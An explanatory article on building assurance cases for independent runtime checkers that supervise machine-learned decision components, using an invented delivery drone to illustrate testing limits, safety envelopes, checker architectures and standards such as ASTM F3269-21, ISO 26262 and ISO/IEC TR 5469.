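# Assurance cases for independent checkers of high-consequence automated decisions

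## What an assurance case is and why a separate checker is added

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies that run nuclear plants, chemical works or offshore platforms write such cases for their regulators, and the practice has spread to software that makes safety-critical decisions by itself, such as when to brake a train or where to send a drone. Some of this software is too complex for testing or analysis alone to show that it is safe. A common solution is to add a checker, a separate and usually simpler component that monitors the software and forces a safe outcome when something goes wrong. The company must then justify the checker as well in the assurance case.

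An assurance case about safety is also called a safety case. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes its three parts as claims, evidence and argument. The claims specify the harms at issue and how much risk is acceptable. The evidence consists of the results of analyses, reviews and tests, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough to support the claims. A case applies only to its stated use and environment, so a case for flying a drone over farmland does not support flying the same drone over a city.

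An older way of approving software leaves two of these parts mostly unwritten. Under DO-178B, long the main guideline for airliner software, developers follow set processes and submit set kinds of evidence. Rushby gives the example of a demanding form of test coverage, where it is not clear whether the tests serve to show that the testing was thorough, that the requirements were good, or that the code does nothing unintended. He thinks this approach can work very well in fields that change slowly, where long experience supports the recommended evidence, and less well for systems unlike those the standard anticipated. A machine-learned component with a checker attached is usually such a system.

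Safety cases developed in British industry, in large part because of disasters. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces them to nuclear licensing under an Act of 1965. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a chemical accident at Seveso in Italy followed two years later. By 1984 British manufacturers that handled dangerous substances had to write safety reports on their own sites. The offshore oil industry adopted the idea later. A fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) recounts that the first was that the operator of each installation should have to submit a safety case to the regulator.

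In all these regimes the operator writes the case and an independent regulator challenges it. Wilkinson thinks that most of the benefit comes from writing it. While preparing its case, one offshore operator found that excessive lengths of pressure-relief pipe had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this. Wilkinson also warns that a safety case can make a poor installation look good, so regulators have to inspect the installation itself. Regulators are not the only readers. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) lists developers, engineers, independent assessors and certification authorities. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds the bodies that audit AI systems across successive versions.

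### Reading a case as a diagram

Real assurance cases are huge, and readers of long prose can easily lose track of which evidence supports which claim, so many authors draw the argument as a diagram. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, names two common notations, Claims-Argument-Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). GSN originated at the University of York in the early 1990s.

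A small GSN diagram for a passenger lift might have a rectangle at the top, called a goal, which holds the main claim: "The lift is acceptably safe to carry passengers." A line with a hollow arrowhead leads sideways from the goal to a box with rounded ends, which gives the context: "Office building, at most eight people." A line with a solid arrowhead leads down from the goal to a parallelogram, called the strategy, which describes the reasoning: "Argue over each hazard on the list." An oval beside the strategy, marked with the letter A, states an assumption: "The list of hazards is complete." Two more goals below the strategy read "The car cannot fall" and "The doors cannot open onto an empty shaft." Each leads down to a circle, called a solution, which points to an item of evidence. The evidence for the first is the brake test report, and the evidence for the second is a fault tree, a chart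 of the combinations of faults that could open the doors at the wrong moment.

The drawing makes it easier to disagree with the author. A sceptical reader of the lift diagram would probably start with the oval, because an assumption in GSN is a statement that the author has chosen not to support. If the list omits fire, the two lower claims could both be true and the top one false. Rushby uses the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a step in the argument, such as this omission or a test report for a different version of the software from the one in service. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group notes that GSN only documents an argument and does not establish that the argument is true.

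### The checker, and an invented drone

The primary system makes the automated decisions. The checker judges those decisions, or their effects, and can block or override them. When it intervenes, a fallback takes over, which may be a single action or a simpler controller. The fallback should bring the system to a safe state, a condition in which the hazard cannot cause harm. The usual example is a stopped train. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep flying. Runtime assurance is the general term for keeping a system safe in operation with a checker, a switch and a fallback, instead of proving the primary system safe beforehand. These parts can be arranged in several ways, and the arrangement affects how good each part has to be.

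In this invented example, with illustrative figures, a delivery drone may fly only inside a permitted area. A machine-learned route planner, the primary system, decides where it goes. If the drone is about to leave the area, a boundary checker stops the motors and opens a parachute. The regulator's target is at most 1 flight in 1,000,000 leaving the area. The planner wrongly directs the drone out of the area on 1 flight in 1,000. Each of these errors creates a demand, an occasion when the checker has to act because the primary system has gone wrong. The company's engineers believe the checker misses 1 demand in 1,000.

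### Why testing the planner is not enough

On its own, the planner falls short of the target by a factor of a thousand. Even if the company improved the planner enough to make a checker unnecessary, it would still have to show the regulator that the planner met the target. The obvious way is to fly the drone many times and count the flights that go off course.

Let p be the chance that any one flight leaves the area, and suppose that p stays constant and that one flight has no bearing on the next. The chance of n flights in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the run has to be so long that a drone with failure probability p would get through it cleanly only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

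n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which for small p is very nearly 3/p. For one in a million it comes to about 3 million flights. A fleet of 100 drones, each making 20 flights a day, would need a little over four years. A single failure spoils the run, and the company would then need about 4.7 million flights in total with no second failure to make the same claim.

Even a test with no failures is limited evidence that the drone is good enough. The 95% means that a drone with a failure rate of one in a million or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this drone has a 95% chance of being good enough. The test flights also have to resemble the flights that the drone will make in service. The regulator would learn little about flights over a city in winter from three million trips over a test range in summer.

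Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the software. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure arising from it. So after any significant change, the period of failure-free operation has to start again, or nearly so. This is awkward for a learned planner, which its developers will want to retrain often. Lee and colleagues add that when an AI product is built on another company's model, the model may change without the product's owner having any control over it.

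A big operator could manage three million flights once, but the classic papers on the limits of testing deal with much harder targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure of such a system is about 10 billion hours, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

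Butler and Finelli also examined the popular shortcut of removing bugs one at a time, plotting how the failure rate falls, and extending the curve. They applied it to programs from an earlier experiment. For one program, the curve reached the target failure rate after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. The shortcut fails because the bugs that matter at that rate are rare, and rare bugs take the longest to find by testing.

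Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by a different argument. They ask what an observer should believe about the future after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no other information and has seen a time t₀ of perfect working, the probability of a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the system has an even chance of lasting as long again. For the drone, 3 million flights without failure would give even odds of no failure in the next 3 million. An observer can expect more than this only by starting with some prior belief, which needs its own justification. In one of their examples, the required median time to failure is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, so the observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

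Regulators approve airliners against a figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, although nobody has tested for a billion hours. Rushby argues in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* that approval has never rested on testing alone. Careful development and review give some confidence, say 90%, that the software contains no critical fault. If it contains none, it will not fail however long it flies, so the chance of a failure-free service life is at least 90%. Test flights and the first months of service with a small fleet then support confidence in the next months with a larger one. Rushby offers this as a plausible after-the-fact model of why certification has worked, and it seems to fit the record.

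It doesn't help with the planner, however, because nobody can be 90% confident that a component is free of critical faults when it heads the wrong way on 1 flight in 1,000. Even a much better planner would be hard to argue for this way, because developers do not build a neural network line by line to a full specification that reviewers could check it against. A boundary checker does far less. It only has to track the drone's position relative to the boundary and act before the drone reaches it, so reviewers can hope to examine all of the checker.

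Adding a checker also makes the testing feasible again. Because the checker is needed only when the planner has erred, it is measured by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when called on. By the formula above, demonstrating a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 demands without a miss. Engineers can stage these demands instead of waiting for the planner to err. Multiplying the planner's 1 in 1,000 by the checker's 1 in 1,000 gives the target of 1 in a million. However, the multiplication is valid only if the checker misses no more than 1 in 1,000 of the demands that the planner's own errors produce, and staged demands may be easier than those.

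### Three things called independence

People who call a checker like this one independent may mean any of three things. Often they mean that the component is independent, so whatever makes the planner go wrong does not also make the checker miss the error. They may mean that the team is independent, so the people who built or verified the checker did not build the planner. Or they may mean that the assessor is independent, so a person or body separate from the developer judges the finished case.

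Evidence for one kind of independence is easily mistaken for evidence of another. DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, sets 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software, and developers must meet 33 of them "with independence". Rushby explains that this means people independent of the developers do the assurance work, so the requirement is about staff. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that when separate teams write programs from one specification, the errors will not necessarily show up independently. If separate teams build the planner and the checker but both programs read the same wrong map, the drone can cross the true boundary without either program detecting a problem. An independent assessor might notice the shared map, but hiring one does not remove it.

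### What the case has to establish

For the drone, the top claim is that at most 1 flight in 1,000,000 leaves the permitted area. Four claims have to hold beneath it:

1. The guarantee that the checker gives is the right one.
2. The checker delivers that guarantee.
3. The planner and the checker do not fail together too often.
4. All of this stays true in service.

The first claim is easy to neglect, because a component can meet all its designers' requirements and still leave people in danger. Rushby's 2008 paper describes an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 that lost two engines because they ran out of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers managed the fuel pumps, and the aircraft took its commands from whichever was healthier. Both had known faults, and the healthier one could not put its commands on the data bus, so the pumps never received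 them. The backup systems did not take over because the computers had not reported that both had failed. Rushby attributes the problem to faulty requirements, and a monitor that compared the computers with their low-level requirements would have found no error. For the drone, the corresponding question is whether staying inside the line on the map actually keeps people on the ground safe.

The second claim most resembles ordinary engineering. It covers the sensors, the software, the motor cut-off and the parachute, because detecting every error is no help if the checker then fails to open the parachute. The third claim is about the two components together, so testing each one separately cannot establish it. The one-in-a-million figure depends entirely on this claim.

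The fourth claim concerns the future, so the evidence for it cannot be complete at approval. The company will retrain the planner, someone will redraw the boundary, and a customer will eventually ask for deliveries in untested weather. Each change can take the drone outside its operating domain, the set of conditions in which it is approved to work, or place new kinds of demands on the checker.

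## Deciding what the checker must guarantee

A checker can enforce only rules written in terms of quantities it can measure. The drone's boundary checker can't enforce "Keep people on the ground safe", but it can enforce "Open the parachute 105 metres from the boundary". The company then has to show that obeying this rule keeps people on the ground safe.

Two published procedures cover this step, both of them guidance rather than binding standards. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), describes how developers can get from a first concept to safety requirements and the arguments behind them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the consultancy Adelard, wrote a set of argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The York method has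 more detail on finding hazardous decisions, and the Adelard templates have more on whether a checker is feasible.

### From a hazard to a decision

The York method begins with the operating domain, which developers have to describe in enough detail to capture differences that matter. For an office robot, "wall" is too coarse, because a laser sensor may not detect a wall made of translucent material. For the drone, "windy" would also be too coarse.

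The developers then walk through each task, mark every point where the system makes a choice, and list its options. For each option, they compare the real state of the world with the state the system has inferred. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a robot with an object in its path. If the robot carries on, it hits the object, whether it failed to detect the object or detected it and chose badly. Stopping can be hazardous too. A driverless car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there may cause the car behind to run into it.

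The same analysis for the invented drone might begin like this:

| What is really ahead | What the planner's data show | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Boundary | Turn back | Safe |
| Boundary | Boundary | Fly on | Drone leaves the area |
| Boundary | Permitted area | Fly on | Drone leaves the area |
| Permitted area | Boundary | Turn back | Late or failed delivery |

In the second row the planner has the right data and makes the wrong choice, and in the third its data are wrong. Hawkins and colleagues leave this difference out of the final description of a hazardous scenario, because what the system has inferred is only a possible cause. The description keeps the task (the drone is flying a delivery route), the state of the environment (the boundary is ahead) and the decision (the planner holds its course). A checker can therefore react to the drone's real position without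 diagnosing the planner's mistake. But it needs its own trustworthy position data, which it may not have if it shares a sensor with the planner.

The list of scenarios may still have gaps. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that it is hard to justify a claim that the list is complete, and suggest consulting a wider range of experts, running more simulations and limiting the first deployment. These measures make gaps less likely but don't rule them out. The drone's engineers could easily list every way of flying across the boundary under power and forget that a drone can also drift across it under its parachute.

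### From a decision to a measurable limit

Hawkins and colleagues want the requirement stated first as behaviour that an outsider could observe, before anyone assigns it to a component. For the drone, it might be "The drone shall not cross the boundary, in flight or during descent." Bloomfield and colleagues would then ask whether the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid, which are separate tests because a set can pass one and fail another. A well-defined requirement is unambiguous, feasible and verifiable. A complete set covers every hazardous situation found and the relevant law and policy. A valid set reduces the risk to a tolerable level, and as far below that as is reasonably practicable.

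The next step is to define a safety envelope, the range of conditions in which the checker lets the primary system continue. Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether there is an envelope that is both safe and useful, and that engineers can describe in terms easier to assure than the primary system. They also ask whether the checker can detect that the system is leaving the envelope, and act on it.

The envelope for the drone has to be smaller than the permitted area, because the fallback needs room to work. A drone 50 metres inside the boundary is still in the permitted area, but if its parachute opens there, the wind may carry it out. The definition of a viable action in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by requiring the action to keep the system within its safety rule and the fallback feasible.

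The engineers therefore work backwards from the boundary. In this illustration the drone flies at 20 m/s, and detection and parachute opening together take 2 seconds. The descent takes 12 seconds in a wind of 5 m/s, and the measured position may be wrong by 5 metres. In the worst case, the drone is heading straight for the boundary with the wind behind it:

warning distance = (speed × reaction time) + (wind × descent time) + position error

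= (20 × 2) + (5 × 12) + 5 = 40 + 60 + 5 = 105 m

The checker's own requirement can now follow a trigger-and-response pattern that Hawkins and colleagues recommend: "When the measured distance to the boundary falls to 105 metres, the checker shall stop the motors and open the parachute."

On a square site 1 kilometre across, this rule's 105-metre strip along every side leaves only 62% of the area for deliveries. In a corridor 200 metres wide it leaves nothing, so the answer to the first Adelard question would be no. The engineers could recover some space by letting the distance vary with speed, since a drone at 10 m/s needs only 85 metres, but the guarantee would then also depend on the speed measurement.

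A slower fallback needs a much larger envelope. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that a driver who takes over from an automated car needs around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering. At 20 m/s, the car travels 700 metres in that time.

A generous margin can make a checker intervene too readily, which creates other dangers. Bloomfield and colleagues list overzealous guards among the reasons to doubt a case, because such guards can make the wider system behave unsafely. Every needless parachute descent brings a drone down somewhere nobody chose, perhaps onto a road. The case must therefore also show that a descent anywhere inside the permitted area is acceptable.

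### What the 105 metres assumes

Each number in the sum is a claim about the world, and some of the claims are easy to miss:

- The 20 m/s is speed over the ground. If it were speed through the air, a 5 m/s tailwind would make the ground speed 25 m/s and add 10 metres.
- The parachute is open within 2 seconds, and the drone then moves sideways only as fast as the wind.
- The drone is never so high that the descent takes more than 12 seconds, or so low that the parachute has no time to open.
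- The wind never exceeds 5 m/s at any height on the way down.
- The position is never wrong by more than 5 metres, and the boundary on the map is in the right place.

Suppose the wind is really 10 m/s. The drone drifts 120 metres during its descent, so the warning distance should have been 165 metres. The checker measures the position within its stated error, raises the alarm at 105 metres and opens the parachute on time, and the drone can still land 60 metres outside the boundary. More testing against the written requirement would not find the problem, because the software meets the requirement and the requirement is wrong.

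Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example of a car that must keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The distance depends on assumed braking performance and road friction, and they require developers to validate these assumptions and record them in the assurance case. They also adapt an established technique in which engineers apply a list of prompt words to each part of a design, adding prompts such as "erroneous but credible". An engineer applying this prompt to the drone's position might consider a satellite fix that looks normal but is 50 metres out, which they would miss if they considered only loss of the signal.

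Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, turn such doubts into things to measure. For each claim in the safety case, the developer writes down a challenge that would defeat it and the evidence that would support the challenge. The developer then decides what to monitor, how to judge the readings, and what result should trigger a response. For the drone, the challenge might be "the wind during flight exceeds 5 m/s". They focus mainly on assumptions that become false in service, but the exercise is just as useful before the first flight, when it may reveal that nobody has planned to measure the wind.

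A limit also needs a margin, because sensors are noisy and their readings lag. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a drone can cope with winds below 15 km/h and gusts up to 20 km/h, but uses 12 km/h as its limit. The delivery company could likewise ground its drones at 4 m/s to avoid flying in winds above the 5 m/s used in the calculation.

### What a checker cannot guarantee

The boundary checker measures position, so it can't protect against hazards that position doesn't reveal. A drone can hit a crane while well inside the permitted area. When no sensor measures the right quantity, developers sometimes use a substitute. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain. It relies on the rain sensor for its automatic wipers, and treats their switch to rapid as if the rain had reached that limit. This is acceptable because the wipers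 switch to rapid below the limit. Wiper speed would be a poor guide to flood water left on the road after the rain had eased.

Some decisions have no safe state to fall back on. An automated insulin pump can raise, lower, hold or stop the dose, and each of these can harm a patient whose blood sugar is moving the wrong way. Hawkins and colleagues ask for a "minimum risk strategy" when a system is outside its operating domain, which is the response that leaves the least danger in the circumstances. Their example of a drone blown out to sea shows why a single fixed response may not be enough, since landing at once could put it in the water. A checker can guarantee that such a strategy starts on time, but not that it will prevent all harm.

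Some harms also cannot be specified precisely enough to check. Hawkins and colleagues include a requirement that the alarms of an insulin pump should not "unnecessarily distract or disturb" intensive-care nurses. A nurse could probably judge this, but it gives a checker no threshold. Machine-learned perception has the same difficulty, because no one can write down in general what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that a guard on behaviour is not feasible where engineers cannot easily define an envelope. Even where an envelope exists, a learned component's output may change greatly after a tiny change in its input, and the checker will miss this as long as every output stays inside the envelope.

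They suggest guarding other things in such cases. One kind of guard monitors the environment, for instance with a light sensor that detects when it is too dark for the drone's camera. Another monitors the learned component for signs of stress, such as an answer that changes when the input barely does. These guards are worth having, but they support a weaker claim. They can show that the component is operating in familiar conditions or that its answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong.

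### When two situations look alike

A checker with a clear rule and a good fallback may also lack the information to tell which of two situations it is in. Wan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss this causes. Their paper is a draft preprint, but this proof is a few lines long and easy to check.

Suppose the drone is 165 metres from the boundary and has no wind sensor. If the wind is 5 m/s, it can safely fly on. If the wind is 10 m/s, the parachute has to open now. The result relates three quantities:

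- **Error (ᾱ)** is the limit on the checker's chance, in the strong wind, of permitting any action that is not viable.
- **Lost usefulness (β)** is the chance, in the light wind, that the checker refuses to let the drone fly on although this is safe. Its usefulness is 1 − β.
- **Distinguishability (δ)** measures how different the two winds look to the checker. For any event that it might observe, compare the probability in one wind with the probability in the other. The largest such difference is δ, which statisticians call the total variation distance. It is 0 if the two winds produce the same observations equally often, and 1 if the checker could always tell them apart.

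Wan and colleagues show that

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Flying on is unsafe in the strong wind, so the checker may permit it there with probability at most ᾱ. The checker's answer depends only on what it observes and possibly on its own randomness, so the probability of permission can differ between the two winds by at most δ. The probability of permission in the light wind is therefore at most ᾱ + δ. The checker's usefulness is its probability of permission in the light wind, so 1 − β can be at most ᾱ + δ, which rearranges to the result.

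If δ is 0.1 and the regulator holds the checker to an error of 1%, its usefulness is at most 0.01 + 0.1, or 11%. It would have to open the parachute on at least 89% of the harmless flights that reached this point. Allowing an error of 5% would raise this limit on usefulness only to 15%. Better software can't exceed these limits, because they apply to every rule that uses the same observations. Watching for longer helps only if the extra observations differ between the two winds. Otherwise, δ stays at 0.1.

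A system with imperfect sensors can still be safe despite this result. Wan and colleagues note that designers can exclude the dangerous situation in advance, or permit only actions that are viable in both situations. If no such action exists, the fallback has to take over. They add that there are other options where the people responsible deliberately accept a limited risk. In a separate result, they examine when a checker's guarantee holds regardless of which primary system it supervises, which is relevant to the evidence for the checker.

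Excluding the strong wind means grounding the drone fleet on days when it might occur, which makes the weather forecast part of the safety case. Using 165 metres in all weather would avoid that but leave only 45% of the square site for deliveries. The company could instead fit a wind sensor to raise δ, but it would then have to account for the sensor's errors and failures.

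## Choosing an architecture and dividing the safety requirement

The drone's checker must open the parachute 105 metres from the boundary. The engineers still have to decide what the checker reads, how it overrides the planner and what takes over afterwards. These choices determine how good each component has to be. A well-placed checker can meet nearly all of a safety requirement, so the planner needs little or no safety grade of its own.

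### Four ways to arrange a checker

| Arrangement | What the checker reads | What happens on disagreement | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | The state of the system, such as its speed and position | A switch gives control to a trusted controller | The trusted controller, which keeps the system running |
| Command and monitor computers | The command computer's inputs and its output | The pair disconnects itself | Another pair, or a simpler form of control |
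| Protection system | Its own sensors on the physical equipment | It acts directly on the equipment, for example by cutting the power | A safe state, such as a shutdown |
| Gate | Each proposed action and the current state | It rejects the action | A new proposal, or a default safe action |

The Simplex architecture pairs an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that engineers can verify. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and the idea of "using simplicity to control complexity" to Lui Sha in 2001. The system keeps working after it switches to the simpler controller, so the architecture suits an airliner. However, the simpler controller has to be able to take over safely from any state in which the switch might happen. Designers also have to prevent "chattering", in which control passes rapidly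 back and forth.

In a command and monitor pair, two computers work out the same command, and the pair disengages if their answers differ by more than a set amount. Airliner flight controls use this arrangement. It catches computer faults quickly, and nobody has to define a safety envelope. But it works only if there is one right answer. Two good route planners might send the drone around opposite sides of a hill, and the comparison would then report a fault even though both routes were safe.

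A protection system monitors the physical equipment instead of the primary system. Reactor shutdown systems work this way, as do train protection systems that apply the brakes when a driver passes a red signal. A protection system can respond to a danger whether it was caused by bad software, a broken motor or a hijacked radio link, provided that its sensors detect it. However, it acts late, when the equipment is already near its limit, and it works only if the equipment has a safe state to go to.

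A gate acts earlier, because it checks each action before it takes effect. If the gate rejects an action, the planner can propose another, so a mistake may cause only a short delay. But a gate protects only against actions whose consequences it can predict. A gate on the drone's routes would reject one that crosses the boundary, but if a faulty compass made the drone drift off an approved route, the gate wouldn't detect it.

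The drone's boundary checker is a protection system. It measures where the drone is, regardless of the route the planner chose, and acts directly on the motors and parachute. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a similar choice that the German Aerospace Center made in a feasibility study of low-altitude cargo flights. If the aircraft leaves its permitted area, the runtime assurance system ends the flight to keep it from flying over a populated area.

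### What ASTM F3269-21 asks of each component

The standards organisation ASTM International has published an architecture for aircraft with a component too complex to certify in the usual way, such as the drone's planner. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) calls this component the "complex function" and surrounds it with four "assured" components, meaning that the designer has enough evidence of how rigorously they were built. ASTM wrote the standard with drones in mind, but says it may also apply to crewed aircraft and ground systems. The standard helps an applicant only if the aviation authority accepts it.

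The input manager receives data from assured and unassured sources, checks that they are valid and consistent, and passes on only data that the other components can trust. ASTM describes one check in which the input manager compares independent measurements using a known model of how the aircraft behaves. If the drone flies at 20 m/s and its satellite position jumps 200 metres in a second, the position must be wrong. The same check could miss an error that grows by a metre each second.

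The safety monitor continuously evaluates the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour, or both. It determines when a recovery function should take over and when the complex function may resume control. ASTM distinguishes the "predefined bounds", which the aircraft must stay within, from the "trigger threshold", at which the monitor acts. For the drone, the bound is the boundary and the threshold is 105 metres inside it. Crossing the threshold is an ordinary demand on the checker. If the drone goes on to cross the bound, that counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system.

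The switch receives the monitor's choice of source and passes only that source's output to the aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the draft of the 2021 edition, explain that a design with several monitors must send the switch one unambiguous selection. Otherwise, one monitor could command a climb while another commanded a landing. On the drone, the switch must cut the motors and block any later command from the planner to restart them.

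The recovery function generates outputs meant to keep the aircraft in a safe state. It may end the flight, as the parachute does, or keep some of the aircraft's functions working. A person can also fill this role. In one of the standard's examples, a machine-learned autopilot has an automatic recovery function and a pilot as a second backup.

ASTM requires all four components (the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function) to meet the assurance level that a safety assessment sets. Nagarajan and colleagues give the rule in the draft, under which engineers first find the level that the complex function's job would demand and then build the components around it to that level. If the job demands level A, the highest, all four need level A, but the complex function does not. The 2021 edition is partly intended to let developers upgrade the complex function after approval with few changes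 to the certification, which would help a company that often retrains its planner.

The components also have to work everywhere the planner does. For each operating condition, Nagarajan and colleagues ask for a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Suppose the drone's parachute needs 20 metres of height to open. The monitor can measure position at any height, but the drone has no working recovery function below 20 metres. The company could develop another recovery function for low flight, or it could forbid the planner to fly below 20 metres and have an assured controller handle take-off and landing.

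F3269-21 does not supply a complete set of requirements for any particular aircraft. The designer has to derive them from the standard, write them into the aircraft's specification, and verify them there. The standard also does not cover the integration of hardware and software. A design could therefore include all four components and still have the wrong trigger distance.

### Integrity levels and the burden on the checker

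IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels. Each level has a band for the chance of a dangerous failure. The standard uses one set of bands for functions that rarely have to act and another for functions that act often or continuously:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand (demands no more than once a year) | Dangerous failures per million hours (more frequent or continuous use) |
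|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

The level also sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function. This matters for software, which fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so engineers can learn little about its reliability from a hardware failure rate.

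The bands let a plant operator reduce risk with a separate safety function instead of perfecting the equipment that creates the risk. If a chemical reactor's ordinary controls let the pressure rise too high once in ten years, a shutdown function that fails on 1 in 1,000 of those occasions reduces the expected rate of unstopped pressure rises to once in 10,000 years.

Each drone makes 20 flights a day, or 7,300 a year, and the planner errs on 1 flight in 1,000, so the checker faces about 7 demands a year. That is frequent enough that the company has to use the hourly bands. The checker misses 1 demand in 1,000, which would put it on the line between levels 2 and 3 in the per-demand bands, but the company would have to restate that figure as dangerous failures per hour before reading off a level. There are two sets of bands because a function that rarely acts can stay broken for months, so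 the main concern is whether it will work when needed. When demands are frequent, a broken function soon faces one, so the rate at which dangerous faults arise matters more.

Car makers use a different scheme. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the highest, and leaves other requirements to ordinary quality management, with no safety grade. ISO's *Road vehicles*, Part 9 of the standard, covers "decomposition", in which engineers divide a requirement between two elements that can each satisfy it. They may split a grade D requirement in three ways:

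- B and B
- C and A
- D and an ungraded part

The splits are easy to remember if A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3, D as 4 and an ungraded part as 0, because each pair adds up to 4. The arithmetic is only a convention about how rigorously to develop the parts. It doesn't mean that two B-grade elements have the failure probability of a D-grade element. Decomposition also leaves the standard's targets for random hardware failures unchanged.

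ISO 26262 applies to road vehicles, but the drone can illustrate the last split. Suppose that the requirement "The drone shall not cross the boundary" has grade D. The company assigns grade D to the checker, including its sensors, motor cut-off and parachute, and leaves the planner ungraded. It can then retrain the planner without developing it to grade D each time. Splitting D into B and B, or into C and A, would be less useful here, because the company would then have to develop a learned planner to a safety grade.

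The split is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent, which engineers have to show through a dependent failure analysis. Suppose the planner and the checker use the same satellite receiver. A 200-metre position error could make the planner fly across the boundary while the checker measures a safe distance. The split would then be invalid, and both elements would go back to grade D. The company couldn't develop its learned planner to that grade, so it would have to restore independence, for example by giving the checker its own position sensor. It could instead keep the shared receiver and develop it to grade D, but the receiver would then need its own protection against the 200-metre error.

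Splitting the requirement this way assigns none of it to the planner, yet the drone's one-in-a-million figure depends on the planner erring on no more than 1 flight in 1,000. If a retrained planner erred on 1 flight in 100, the checker would still have its grade D, but ten times as many drones would leave the area. The company therefore still needs evidence about the planner, even though it is ungraded. Nagarajan and colleagues cite work on autopilots by Hook and others that allows partial credit for assurance work already done on the complex function.

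### Supervising AI with conventional functions

Established functional safety standards contain little guidance on AI, and some forbid its use. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment under AI control. As a technical report, it offers information and advice rather than requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it unchanged as an Indian standard.

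TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety, and two of its levels cover AI outside the safety function. Level D is for AI that cannot affect the safety function because the designers have segregated it and controlled its behaviour. Developers can then apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards. Level C is for AI that affects the safety function indirectly, and TR 5469 gives the example of AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The drone's planner does this, so it seems to belong at level C even with a completely separate checker. The company would then need an appropriate set of requirements for the planner as well.

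According to the report, a robust architecture is preferable to improving the AI alone. The report describes three options, which designers can use alone or together: a conventional backup with a monitor that switches to it, a supervisor that limits the AI's actions, and several AI components whose outputs the system combines or puts to a vote. The monitor may also use AI, but developers must then justify its independence from the primary system.

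Monitoring can also go wrong in ways that TR 5469 describes. A simple range check on the inputs is unlikely to detect gaps in the training data, especially when there are many inputs. A check on the outputs must allow for momentum, as the drone's 105 metres do. If the limits are too tight, the AI behaves much like the limiter, so there is little point in using AI.

For moving systems, the report suggests using control theory to compute a set of states within which a conventional controller can always keep the system. The supervisor switches to that controller before the system leaves the set. The guarantee holds only for a limited range of worst-case conditions, and the sets are usually conservative.

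The successor to TR 5469 is TS 22440, a technical specification in three parts. Part 1 sets requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, and its scope again includes conventional functions that keep an AI system safe. Part 2 provides guidance, according to *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft in spring 2026, with comments due by 11 April according to ISO/IEC's project record, *Artificial intelligence*. A developer designing a checker now therefore has the advice in TR 5469, but probably not a finished set of requirements and examples to replace it.

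### Isolation or cooperation

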